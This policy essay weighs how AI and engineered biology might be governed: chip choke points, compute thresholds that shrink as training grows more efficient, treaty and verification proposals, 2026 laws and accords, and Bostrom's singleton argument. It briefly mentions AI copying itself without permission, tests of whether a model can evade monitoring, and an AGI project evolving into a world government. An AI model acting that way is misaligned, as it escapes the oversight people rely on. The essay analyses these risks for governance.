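One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading AI chips. That is a much narrower choke point than the 200 or so companies that sell long pieces of made-to-order DNA.

Developers also need many chips at once. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would occupy at least 200,000 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they would draw nearly 300 megawatts. A site that large shows up in satellite images and in demand on the power grid, and is probably harder to hide than a centrifuge hall, which can fit inside a mountain.

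The United States has used this choke point since October 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The leading developers are also concentrated in those two countries, so a limit on the largest training runs would require far fewer governments to agree than a pandemic treaty does. That doesn't make agreement likely, since the Baruch Plan also depended mainly on two governments and failed.

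### Files that nobody can recall

Stolen uranium is missing from the plant it came from, so the IAEA can look for theft by comparing the plant's records with the material actually there. A thief who copies an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so the same kind of check would not reveal the theft.

Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A treaty could stop developers from training stronger models, but governments could not retrieve the copies of released models already on private computers.

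AI also has both of the features that, according to Vaynman and Volpe, make arms control difficult. Its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, because the same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or software that plans a cyberattack. Both armies and ordinary businesses also use those chips. AI therefore probably belongs in their "dead zone" for arms control, with cyber weapons.

| Feature | Fissile material | Engineered biology | AI |
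|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Made-to-order DNA | Advanced chips |
| Visible from outside | Large plants, usually | Rarely | Large data centres, but not what the chips are computing |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Possible by growing it | Almost free |
| Civilian use | Narrow | Wide | Very wide |
| Amount needed to do harm | Fixed by physics | Tiny, since microbes multiply | Falling as methods improve |

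AI therefore resembles fissile material while a developer is training a large model, and biology once the weights have been released or leaked. The factor in the table's last row matters most for any lasting treaty, because it determines how long AI will continue to resemble fissile material.

### A threshold that goes out of date

Several laws set the threshold for regulating a model by its training compute, the total number of operations in its training run. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk.

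The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then modelled capability as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra computing helps and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

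If that rate continues, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need roughly 3 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶/6²) after two years. The last column of this table assumes Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in 2025, running at 40% of their top speed.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,900 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 810 |
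| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 140 |

A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations would stop catching that capability almost immediately, and within three years a developer could reproduce it with computers that fit in a large room. If the IAEA's significant quantity of uranium-235 shrank at the same rate, it would fall from 25 kg to about 700 grams in two years.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three model families, all made by Meta, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. But even a threefold yearly gain would cut the requirement by a factor of nine in two years.

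Whether this ruins a threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. A rule meant to cover whichever models are most advanced can work for longer, because the leading developers may use their efficiency gains to build stronger models instead of shrinking their training runs. A rule meant to prevent access to a particular ability, such as expert help with making a virus, fails as soon as developers can train a model with that ability while staying below the threshold.

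Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations already misses some leading models. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below that level, many of them far below, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said these included some models that advanced the frontier. He added that relying on the threshold had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

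Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. At a sixfold yearly gain, that tenfold cut would offset about fifteen months of progress. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more universities and ordinary companies, until regulators had as many people to monitor as there are laboratories under the BWC.

The disclosure prompted an argument among people who design AI treaties. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread, calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. A commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones, and guessed that matching those would still take 10²⁶ operations or more. Another commenter thought that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. These positions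 are compatible, because monitoring chips might work now and fail in a few years.

### Counting something other than chips

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit would not go out of date just because training became more efficient.

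In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code. Kaplan compared loss with an index that combines many tests of finished models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

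The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into units differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including outside auditors working inside the companies and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. That is probably right, but two governments could argue for years about whether a model had passed a test, whereas an inspector can count chips without relying on anyone's opinion.

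### Four kinds of agreement

The best-known proposal is an agency modelled on the IAEA that would inspect and audit any AI project above a certain size or capability. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested it in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Its job would be harder than the IAEA's, because a uranium inspector has to establish whether material is missing, while an AI inspector would also have to judge whether a model is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

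The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to stop development instead, because it expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also require groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to be kept in monitored buildings.

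If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fall below MIRI's limit in about two and a half years. The draft treaty would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. The ban is a logical step, but it makes the treaty's task more like regulating biology than controlling uranium, since a new algorithm may need only a few researchers and some small experiments. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

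A third idea is joint development. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose a single international laboratory with the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted something close to this for uranium, and it would simplify inspection in the same way. It would also require the leading companies and governments to give up their lead to an institution they don't control.

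Red lines would require much less of governments. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Possible examples are launching nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission. Nearly every government could sign up to such a list, as they did to the BWC, but it would have the same weakness as the BWC unless someone could check compliance.

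### What an inspector could see

Inspectors could verify the hardware fairly well. Satellites can find large data centres, electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips are running, and sales records show who bought them. Inspectors could then count the chips, much as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor. A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from computers at known places. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be.

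Verifying what the chips are computing is much harder. Reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers, because the model spends most of its time producing answers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model's weights, so that an inspector could later rerun part of the training and check whether the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025), a report for RAND, combines similar chip features with separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheater would have to defeat several checks. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on projects using thousands of advanced chips, but that much of the engineering remains to be done.

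Those methods would not detect a stolen copy of the weights, a better algorithm or a run on a few hundred unregistered chips. Millions of existing chips lack the new features, the same problem that older DNA synthesis machines pose. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies too, because a device that reveals enough about a computation to satisfy a rival might also reveal military work or a company's methods.

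At present, outsiders often can't check even a company's own promises. In November Anthropic said it had moved the start of its next large training run from that month to January, partly to improve security. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, asks how anyone outside the company would know. Anthropic's share prospectus had also mentioned a delay, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the critic believes the schedule did change in some way. Investor law gives some reason to trust the announcement, but a rival government would probably want better evidence.

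### Promises and laws in December 2026

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. The binding rules are national, state or European. Rival governments have agreed only to declarations and channels for talks.

| Measure | Binding? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for companies selling in the EU | Requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents |
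| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| US export controls | Yes | Restrict foreign access to advanced chips |
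| US pre-release access | Voluntary on paper | Gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release |
| White House accord | No | Commits six companies to internal controls and audits |
| US-China dialogue | No | Provides a channel for incidents and exchanges of views |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | Assess evidence and bring governments together |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed | Would set international principles |

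In the United States, the line between voluntary and compulsory AI rules is blurred. A June 2026 executive order said it created no licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A government with that power can turn a request into something close to an order. But that government answers only to American law, so its power does not reassure Chinese officials.

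The White House accord is more detailed than most declarations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. At a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those dates at least make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises.

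On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", with four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risk, and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, will agree to it at a summit on 27–28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

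At the sixfold rate, the computing needed for today's capabilities will have fallen by more than 80% by then. President Trump is also a doubtful partner. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his September post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It adds that the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

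Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives the example of AI agents breaking into one country's infrastructure, in which case the other country might urgently need to show that it had not ordered an attack. The channel's value will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

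The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China had threatened countermeasures. Export controls preserve American control of the chip choke point, but they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually remove that choke point.

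The two governments also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is a problem for any treaty based on chips because it lets a developer that is behind copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights or repeating the full training.

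### Pathogen research as a rehearsal

Some people who want to ban dangerous AI have suggested practising by first campaigning for a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research on microbes. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, an online discussion, sets out the reasoning. Campaigners would learn what works, or at least which obstacles they can't overcome. A failed attempt would also do less damage than clumsy AI regulation, which might turn the industry against all limits or make AI safety the cause of one political party.

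Banning this research should be comparatively easy, because few laboratories do it, public money pays for much of it, and no large industry depends on it. Yet fifteen years after the ferret experiments, there is no international ban. One participant in the discussion concludes from this that there is little hope of regulating AI, on which companies have staked hundreds of billions of dollars.

That is a reasonable warning, but a ban on gain-of-function research has hardly been tried. The same discussion includes a recollection that biosecurity specialists preferred other measures, which may partly explain why there is no ban. Efforts to control the research have also lacked what helped nuclear controls most, a choke point and great powers with a strong interest in using it. AI has a choke point for now, and American and Chinese leaders have at least put its risks on their agenda.

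The slow progress in regulating pathogen research is therefore most discouraging for proposals to ban AI research itself, because small teams can do that work in ordinary offices. It is weaker evidence against a limit on very large training runs, because inspectors could visit the buildings and count the chips.

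## Does regulating synthetic biology and AI require a singleton?

Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they cannot reliably find every copied AI model or every laboratory that could grow a dangerous microbe. Some people conclude that treaties between independent states will never control such technologies. Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong's *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments*, posted on the web forum LessWrong on 5 July 2013, argues that a single world government, "or at least greater global coordination", would reduce most of the largest risks. He expects that nuclear war would become less likely, the world would respond to pandemics with one strategy, and workable rules on synthetic biology or AI would become "at least conceivable".

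Armstrong claims only that a world government would help, but a commenter on the post goes further. The commenter thinks the WHO has a fairly good record on pandemics and that the rules on fissile material work acceptably wherever someone can enforce them, but that regulating synthetic biology and AI is "essentially impossible without a singleton or extreme global coordination". The commenter gives no argument for this last claim. The fullest argument comes from Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "singleton".

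### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would each be a singleton. A singleton doesn't have to be a government. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count them as one agency. He would also count a moral code that enforces itself. If the code requires its followers to favour one another, then once enough people follow it and can tell who complies, outsiders do better by joining, much as countries did when the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members.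 If the code spreads to everyone and guides behaviour in enough detail, it is a singleton, even though the people living under it may want very different things.

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations. That trend is weak evidence that a singleton will follow, because the United Nations left its members sovereign, and the United States and Argentina have recently shown that a state can freely leave one of its agencies.

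### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to pulling balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks no one has drawn a black one yet more because of luck than care.

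Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass instead of fissile material.

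Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. A government could have shut every physics department, but some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. No one could have confiscated all the world's glass. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

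From this he hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many people and governments pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

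Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. COVID-19's 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 were about 0.2% of the population, and even the 150 million deaths in the Johns Hopkins exercise would be under 2%. An engineered pandemic could therefore kill more people than the Second World War and still fall far short of his threshold. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

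### Four vulnerabilities and their remedies

Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could have this effect.

| Type | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states won't police |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Global governance |
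| 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each gain from doing a little harm, and the harm adds up | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would choose to use it | Neither directly, though better risk assessment might help |

The last of these names comes from an extremely unlikely accident in which a physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Serious miscalculations do happen, though. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15.

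Preventive policing means stopping people before they act, with almost no failures. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, monitored by AI for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. Global governance means being able to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to refuse. Bostrom notes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose rules in an emergency would suffice.

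Bostrom finds gentler remedies too weak. Stopping all research is unrealistic and would itself be catastrophic, although delaying the most dangerous work could allow time to develop defences. Reducing the number of would-be attackers does surprisingly little to lower the risk. Suppose 10,000 people would use some new weapon, and the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation is between one and 10,000, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if more than 5,000 attacks are needed, which has a probability of log₁₀(2)/4, or about 7.5%. Bostrom's own estimate is a 5% or 10% reduction in risk.

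The biological case calls for both policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people working for a year could produce a germ that would kill billions after a single release. Every state would then have to watch its own population closely enough to stop any such group. A state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates.

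AI fits more than one of these types. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence under "safe first strike", because the leading developer might have to launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless. Preventing such a race mainly requires agreement among the few governments that host these developers. An AI model that lets almost anyone make a pathogen is closer to "easy nukes". If every developer wrongly believed that a system was safe, a singleton could make the same mistake.

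Bostrom's argument implies that policing and global governance might have to exist before a black ball appears, because it might leave only hours or days to respond. This could happen if, for example, a blogger explained how anyone could misuse a newly published laboratory result. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear weapons might destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Bostrom suggests that states could build a surveillance system and leave it mostly unused, while admitting that this would make tyranny easier.

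The history of treaties supports his worry about delay. The 2005 amendment to the nuclear material convention took eleven years to enter into force. But that history also counts against his solution, because governments would have to give up far more than they refused to give up after Hiroshima, and before they had seen the danger.

In his paper, Bostrom gives no overall verdict for or against such powers. He says that the hypothesis provides a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and that other considerations might outweigh it.

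### The argument in five premises

Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong sets out the argument for the stronger claim in this form, but it seems to need these premises:

1. Progress in biology or AI will give many people, or a few governments, the means to cause a global catastrophe.
2. At least one of them will cause it, on purpose or through recklessness, unless someone prevents it.
3. Only near-perfect prevention in every capable state would keep the risk acceptably low.
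4. States that are free to refuse, cheat or leave will not all achieve this in time.
5. A singleton, or extreme global coordination, could make them achieve it.

The prediction about technology is plausible, but Bostrom's version doesn't say when. "At some point" could mean five years or two hundred, and a government deciding how much sovereignty to give up needs to know which. AI models now beat expert virologists on written tests, but the 2025 trial with beginners found no clear gain in laboratory success, and nobody has shown that a small team could make a germ that kills a billion people.

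Whether someone would use such a weapon depends on how many people have both the will and the ability. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, or at least 8,000 people worldwide. If one person in a million had the necessary skill, and skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.008. If one in a thousand had the skill, it would be eight. So even if the premise is false today, it could become true within a few years as tools get cheaper.

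Bostrom names two groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons, al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Aum sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but it had grown a harmless vaccine strain, so at that time lack of skill was a bigger obstacle than lack of motivation.

The best-supported prediction is that some states will fail to comply. The Soviet Union broke the BWC from the start, North Korea left the NPT, and eleven governments rejected even the mild health amendments of 2024. Sometimes all states comply, as they eventually did in eradicating smallpox, but that campaign could still succeed despite years of delay in the last few countries.

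Whether a singleton would do better is much less certain. Another commenter under Armstrong's post objects that governments with full authority over their own territory still mishandle predictable storms and earthquakes. In reply, someone points out that many countries manage their forests well, while overfishing has devastated the oceans, which countries share. But a forest can be divided into plots that one company can look after, while a fishery needs quotas that even a single government finds hard to enforce. Canada took control of most of the cod grounds off Newfoundland in 1977, but the stock had collapsed by 1992.

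### One hundred and ninety-five chances to fail

The demand for near-perfect prevention rests on a simple sum. Suppose each of 195 states has a 1% chance each year of failing to stop a catastrophe, and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least one state fails is

1 − 0.99¹⁹⁵ ≈ 86%.

To hold the world's total risk of a catastrophe to 1% a year, each state's chance of causing one would have to be about 0.005% a year, or one failure in roughly 19,400 years. Even then, the world would have a 63% chance of a catastrophe within a century. Bostrom notes that with enough independent actors, somebody is almost certain to act, as happened with horsepox.

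The 1% is an invented figure for a future in which the means to cause such a catastrophe have spread. It can't apply to the present, because the chance of getting through ten years without one would then be about three in a billion. The result of the calculation depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 195 independent states, 1% each | 86% |
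| The same average, but the risk is 0.1% in ten years out of eleven and 10% in the other | 25% on average |
| Only 27 states could fail | 24% |
| Only two states could fail | 2% |
| 195 states, but defences contain nine failures out of ten | 18% |
| 195 states, with each state's own risk cut to 0.5% | 62% |

States' failures are unlikely to be independent. A published method or a newly released AI model would raise the risk everywhere at once, and a good detection tool would lower it everywhere. If the average number of failures per year stays the same, this clustering makes a year with any failures less likely, but a bad year could have dozens.

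States also differ in what they can do. Revill counted 27 countries with laboratories at the highest level of containment, and the leading AI developers are concentrated in two. If the danger could come only from those countries, an agreement would need far fewer members. That helps more with AI training than with biology, because a small team may be able to do dangerous work in an ordinary laboratory, and those are nearly everywhere.

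The calculation also assumes that no failure can be contained. Doctors contained SARS after it had reached several continents, and better vaccines, air filters or quarantine might contain some engineered outbreaks too. But defences that left an 18% yearly risk of catastrophe would still leave an 86% risk over ten years, so they would delay a catastrophe more than prevent one.

The last row is a problem for supporters of a singleton. Suppose half of each state's 1% comes from unwillingness to act and half from incompetence. A world authority that made every government willing, and changed nothing else, would leave a 62% chance of catastrophe each year. The remaining risk comes from poor policing, which is why Bostrom also calls for effective policing. He notes that even well-run states fail to prevent every murder.

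### One option under two names?

The two options in "a singleton or extreme global coordination" overlap. Coordination with near-universal participation, intrusive verification and dependable enforcement would look much like Bostrom's self-enforcing code. Under the definition in the EA Forum's entry on the term, humanity would only have to behave roughly like one coherent agent to count as a singleton.

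Such a broad definition makes the claim less informative. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. If the word covers any arrangement with that ability, then saying that a global coordination problem requires a singleton is close to saying that solving it requires something able to solve it. The claim becomes interesting, and might be false, only if "singleton" means an authority that states cannot refuse or leave.

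Unlike a treaty such as the NPT, which a member can leave on three months' notice, a singleton could stop its members from leaving, because by definition it can defeat threats to its own supremacy. A singleton also controls taxes and territory, which a treaty on DNA or computer chips could leave alone. A commenter under Armstrong's post wonders about something in between, a "non-sovereign singleton" that would deal only with the gravest risks. As an example of an organisation with its own taxes but no sovereignty, the commenter gives the medieval Catholic Church, which collected tithes across Europe while European states fought one another. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was perhaps the closest governments have come to proposing a non-sovereign singleton.

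The hardest part of extreme coordination is enforcing rules against the strongest states. An institution that could reliably punish the United States or China would have a power over them that no treaty body has ever had, and within the field it regulated, it would be hard to distinguish from a singleton. In the nuclear system, great powers have mostly enforced the rules on other states.

That weakness may matter less for a germ that a small group could release. An uncontrolled pandemic would kill people in both the United States and China, so both governments have reason to police their own laboratories and press other states to do the same. In a race for superintelligence, each government might prefer winning to stopping. At least while training still needs very large data centres, AI involves fewer governments than biology but their interests conflict more, so the argument for an authority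 above them is stronger.

The race might also produce a singleton without anyone's agreement, even if states had rejected one as too great a sacrifice for regulating AI. *AGI and World Government*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, could evolve into a world government. The note therefore favours a project that several democracies run together under explicitly temporary rules.

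### What the two records can test

The records on pandemics and fissile material mostly show whether states comply when they are free to refuse. The 2013 comment's verdict on pandemics holds up poorly, since it predates the slow response to Ebola in 2014 and the delays of early 2020. But much of the failure in 2020 was incompetence, such as the faulty American test kits, which more authority would not have fixed.

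Fissile-material controls are a more hopeful case, but their success may not transfer to synthetic biology and AI. Nuclear controls depend on the scarcity of weapons material, and Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario imagines a world without that scarcity. The nuclear system can also survive failures. North Korea has had nuclear weapons for twenty years, and inspectors have lost track of about ten significant quantities of Iranian uranium, without a catastrophe so far. With the germ Bostrom imagines, a single failure of that size would be enough to cause one.

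Neither record can show whether anyone will invent such a germ. They also can't show that a singleton would prevent its use, because there has never been one. The smallpox campaign is the best evidence that separate states can all be brought to take the steps needed against one danger, and it succeeded with no authority above them. But no government was trying to keep smallpox circulating, and nobody could redesign the virus to evade the vaccine.

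## Would a singleton be worse than the risk, and what could work without one?

Nobody has lived under a singleton, so there is no record of how one would treat the people it ruled. Armstrong expects a world government to reduce most of the largest risks, but he warns that it could create a new one, a stable global tyranny. With modern surveillance, such a tyranny might keep everyone alive yet permanently ruin humanity's prospects, so Armstrong's *Singleton* counts it as an existential risk.

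### How a tyranny could last

The economist Bryan Caplan estimates the danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He argues that totalitarian regimes were extremely stable for as long as their leaders believed in them. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. The threat to such regimes came from party members who privately doubted the system and rose to the top. Richer, freer countries abroad gave them reason to doubt. Future technology might let a party screen its members with brain scans or genetic tests, or keep one leader alive indefinitely. A world government would leave party members no foreign countries to compare with their own.

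Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one.

The gap between 0.1% and 25% probably overstates the danger of founding a world government. The lower figure is small almost by definition, because a totalitarian world government can hardly exist alongside nearly 200 independent countries. The higher figure could also include futures in which a totalitarian state creates the world government by conquering everyone else. Caplan thinks that route is unlikely. He expects any world government to begin democratically and fears that it would later become totalitarian, with no free country left outside it. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian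 one better than the present system does.

Armstrong finds more hope in history. Dictatorships don't seem very stable to him, since the Soviet Union and China both became less repressive after Stalin and Mao without a revolution. He thinks regimes are most likely to get worse soon after a violent transition, and unlikely to get much worse after the first few generations of leaders. But he calls this a very informal picture, and both countries had foreign rivals. He also can't find a good example of a large, recent democracy cut off from the rest of the world.

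*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, ranks this risk somewhat below its highest priorities because it would take several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. A world government would make the first step easier, because a faction would need to capture only one government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere to move.

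### Weighing tyranny against catastrophe

Suppose a singleton lowers the probability of a catastrophe by c and raises the probability of a lasting tyranny by t, over the same period. Let C and T stand for how bad the catastrophe and the tyranny would be. The singleton is worth having only if

c × C > t × T.

Taken at face value, Caplan's figures give a t of 24.9 percentage points over a thousand years. The table uses that value and treats the two outcomes as equally bad. A yearly risk of r is equivalent to a thousand-year risk of 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰.

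| Yearly risk of catastrophe without a singleton | Share of the yearly risk that a singleton removes | Fall in the thousand-year risk | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | All | 9.5 points | No |
| 0.1% | Half | 23.9 points | No, narrowly |
| 0.1% | Nine-tenths | 53.7 points | Yes |
| 1% | Half | 0.7 points | No |
| 1% | Nine-tenths | 36.8 points | Yes |

Halving a 1% annual risk still leaves a catastrophe almost certain within a thousand years. It would come after about 200 years on average instead of 100, but the formula doesn't include any benefit from the delay.

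If a singleton raised the risk of tyranny by only 5 percentage points, it would be worth having in every case but that one. If a thousand years of tyranny were three times as bad as the catastrophe, a singleton would never be worth having. That weighting is plausible because civilisation might recover from a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, the threshold Bostrom uses. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism could be worse than extinction, though he also wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

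Nobody can measure these inputs, so the formula is mostly useful for finding where people disagree. It also explains why Armstrong would postpone arguments about safeguards such as complete government transparency. A safeguard changes the decision only if a singleton would be worth having with it but not without it.

### One government with the same quarrels

A commenter under Armstrong's post doubts that a singleton would remove much risk. Conflicts between states would become conflicts between interest groups within one state, which is "not a reduction to a solved problem". Countries already suffer wars of secession, ethnic violence and terrorism, and a world government would rule a more diverse population than any existing country.

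Another commenter replies that warring political parties are generally less dangerous than warring states. That is true in a stable democracy, but China's Taiping civil war (1850–1864) killed at least 20 million people by most estimates. A singleton would do better than separate states only if its losing factions accepted its authority.

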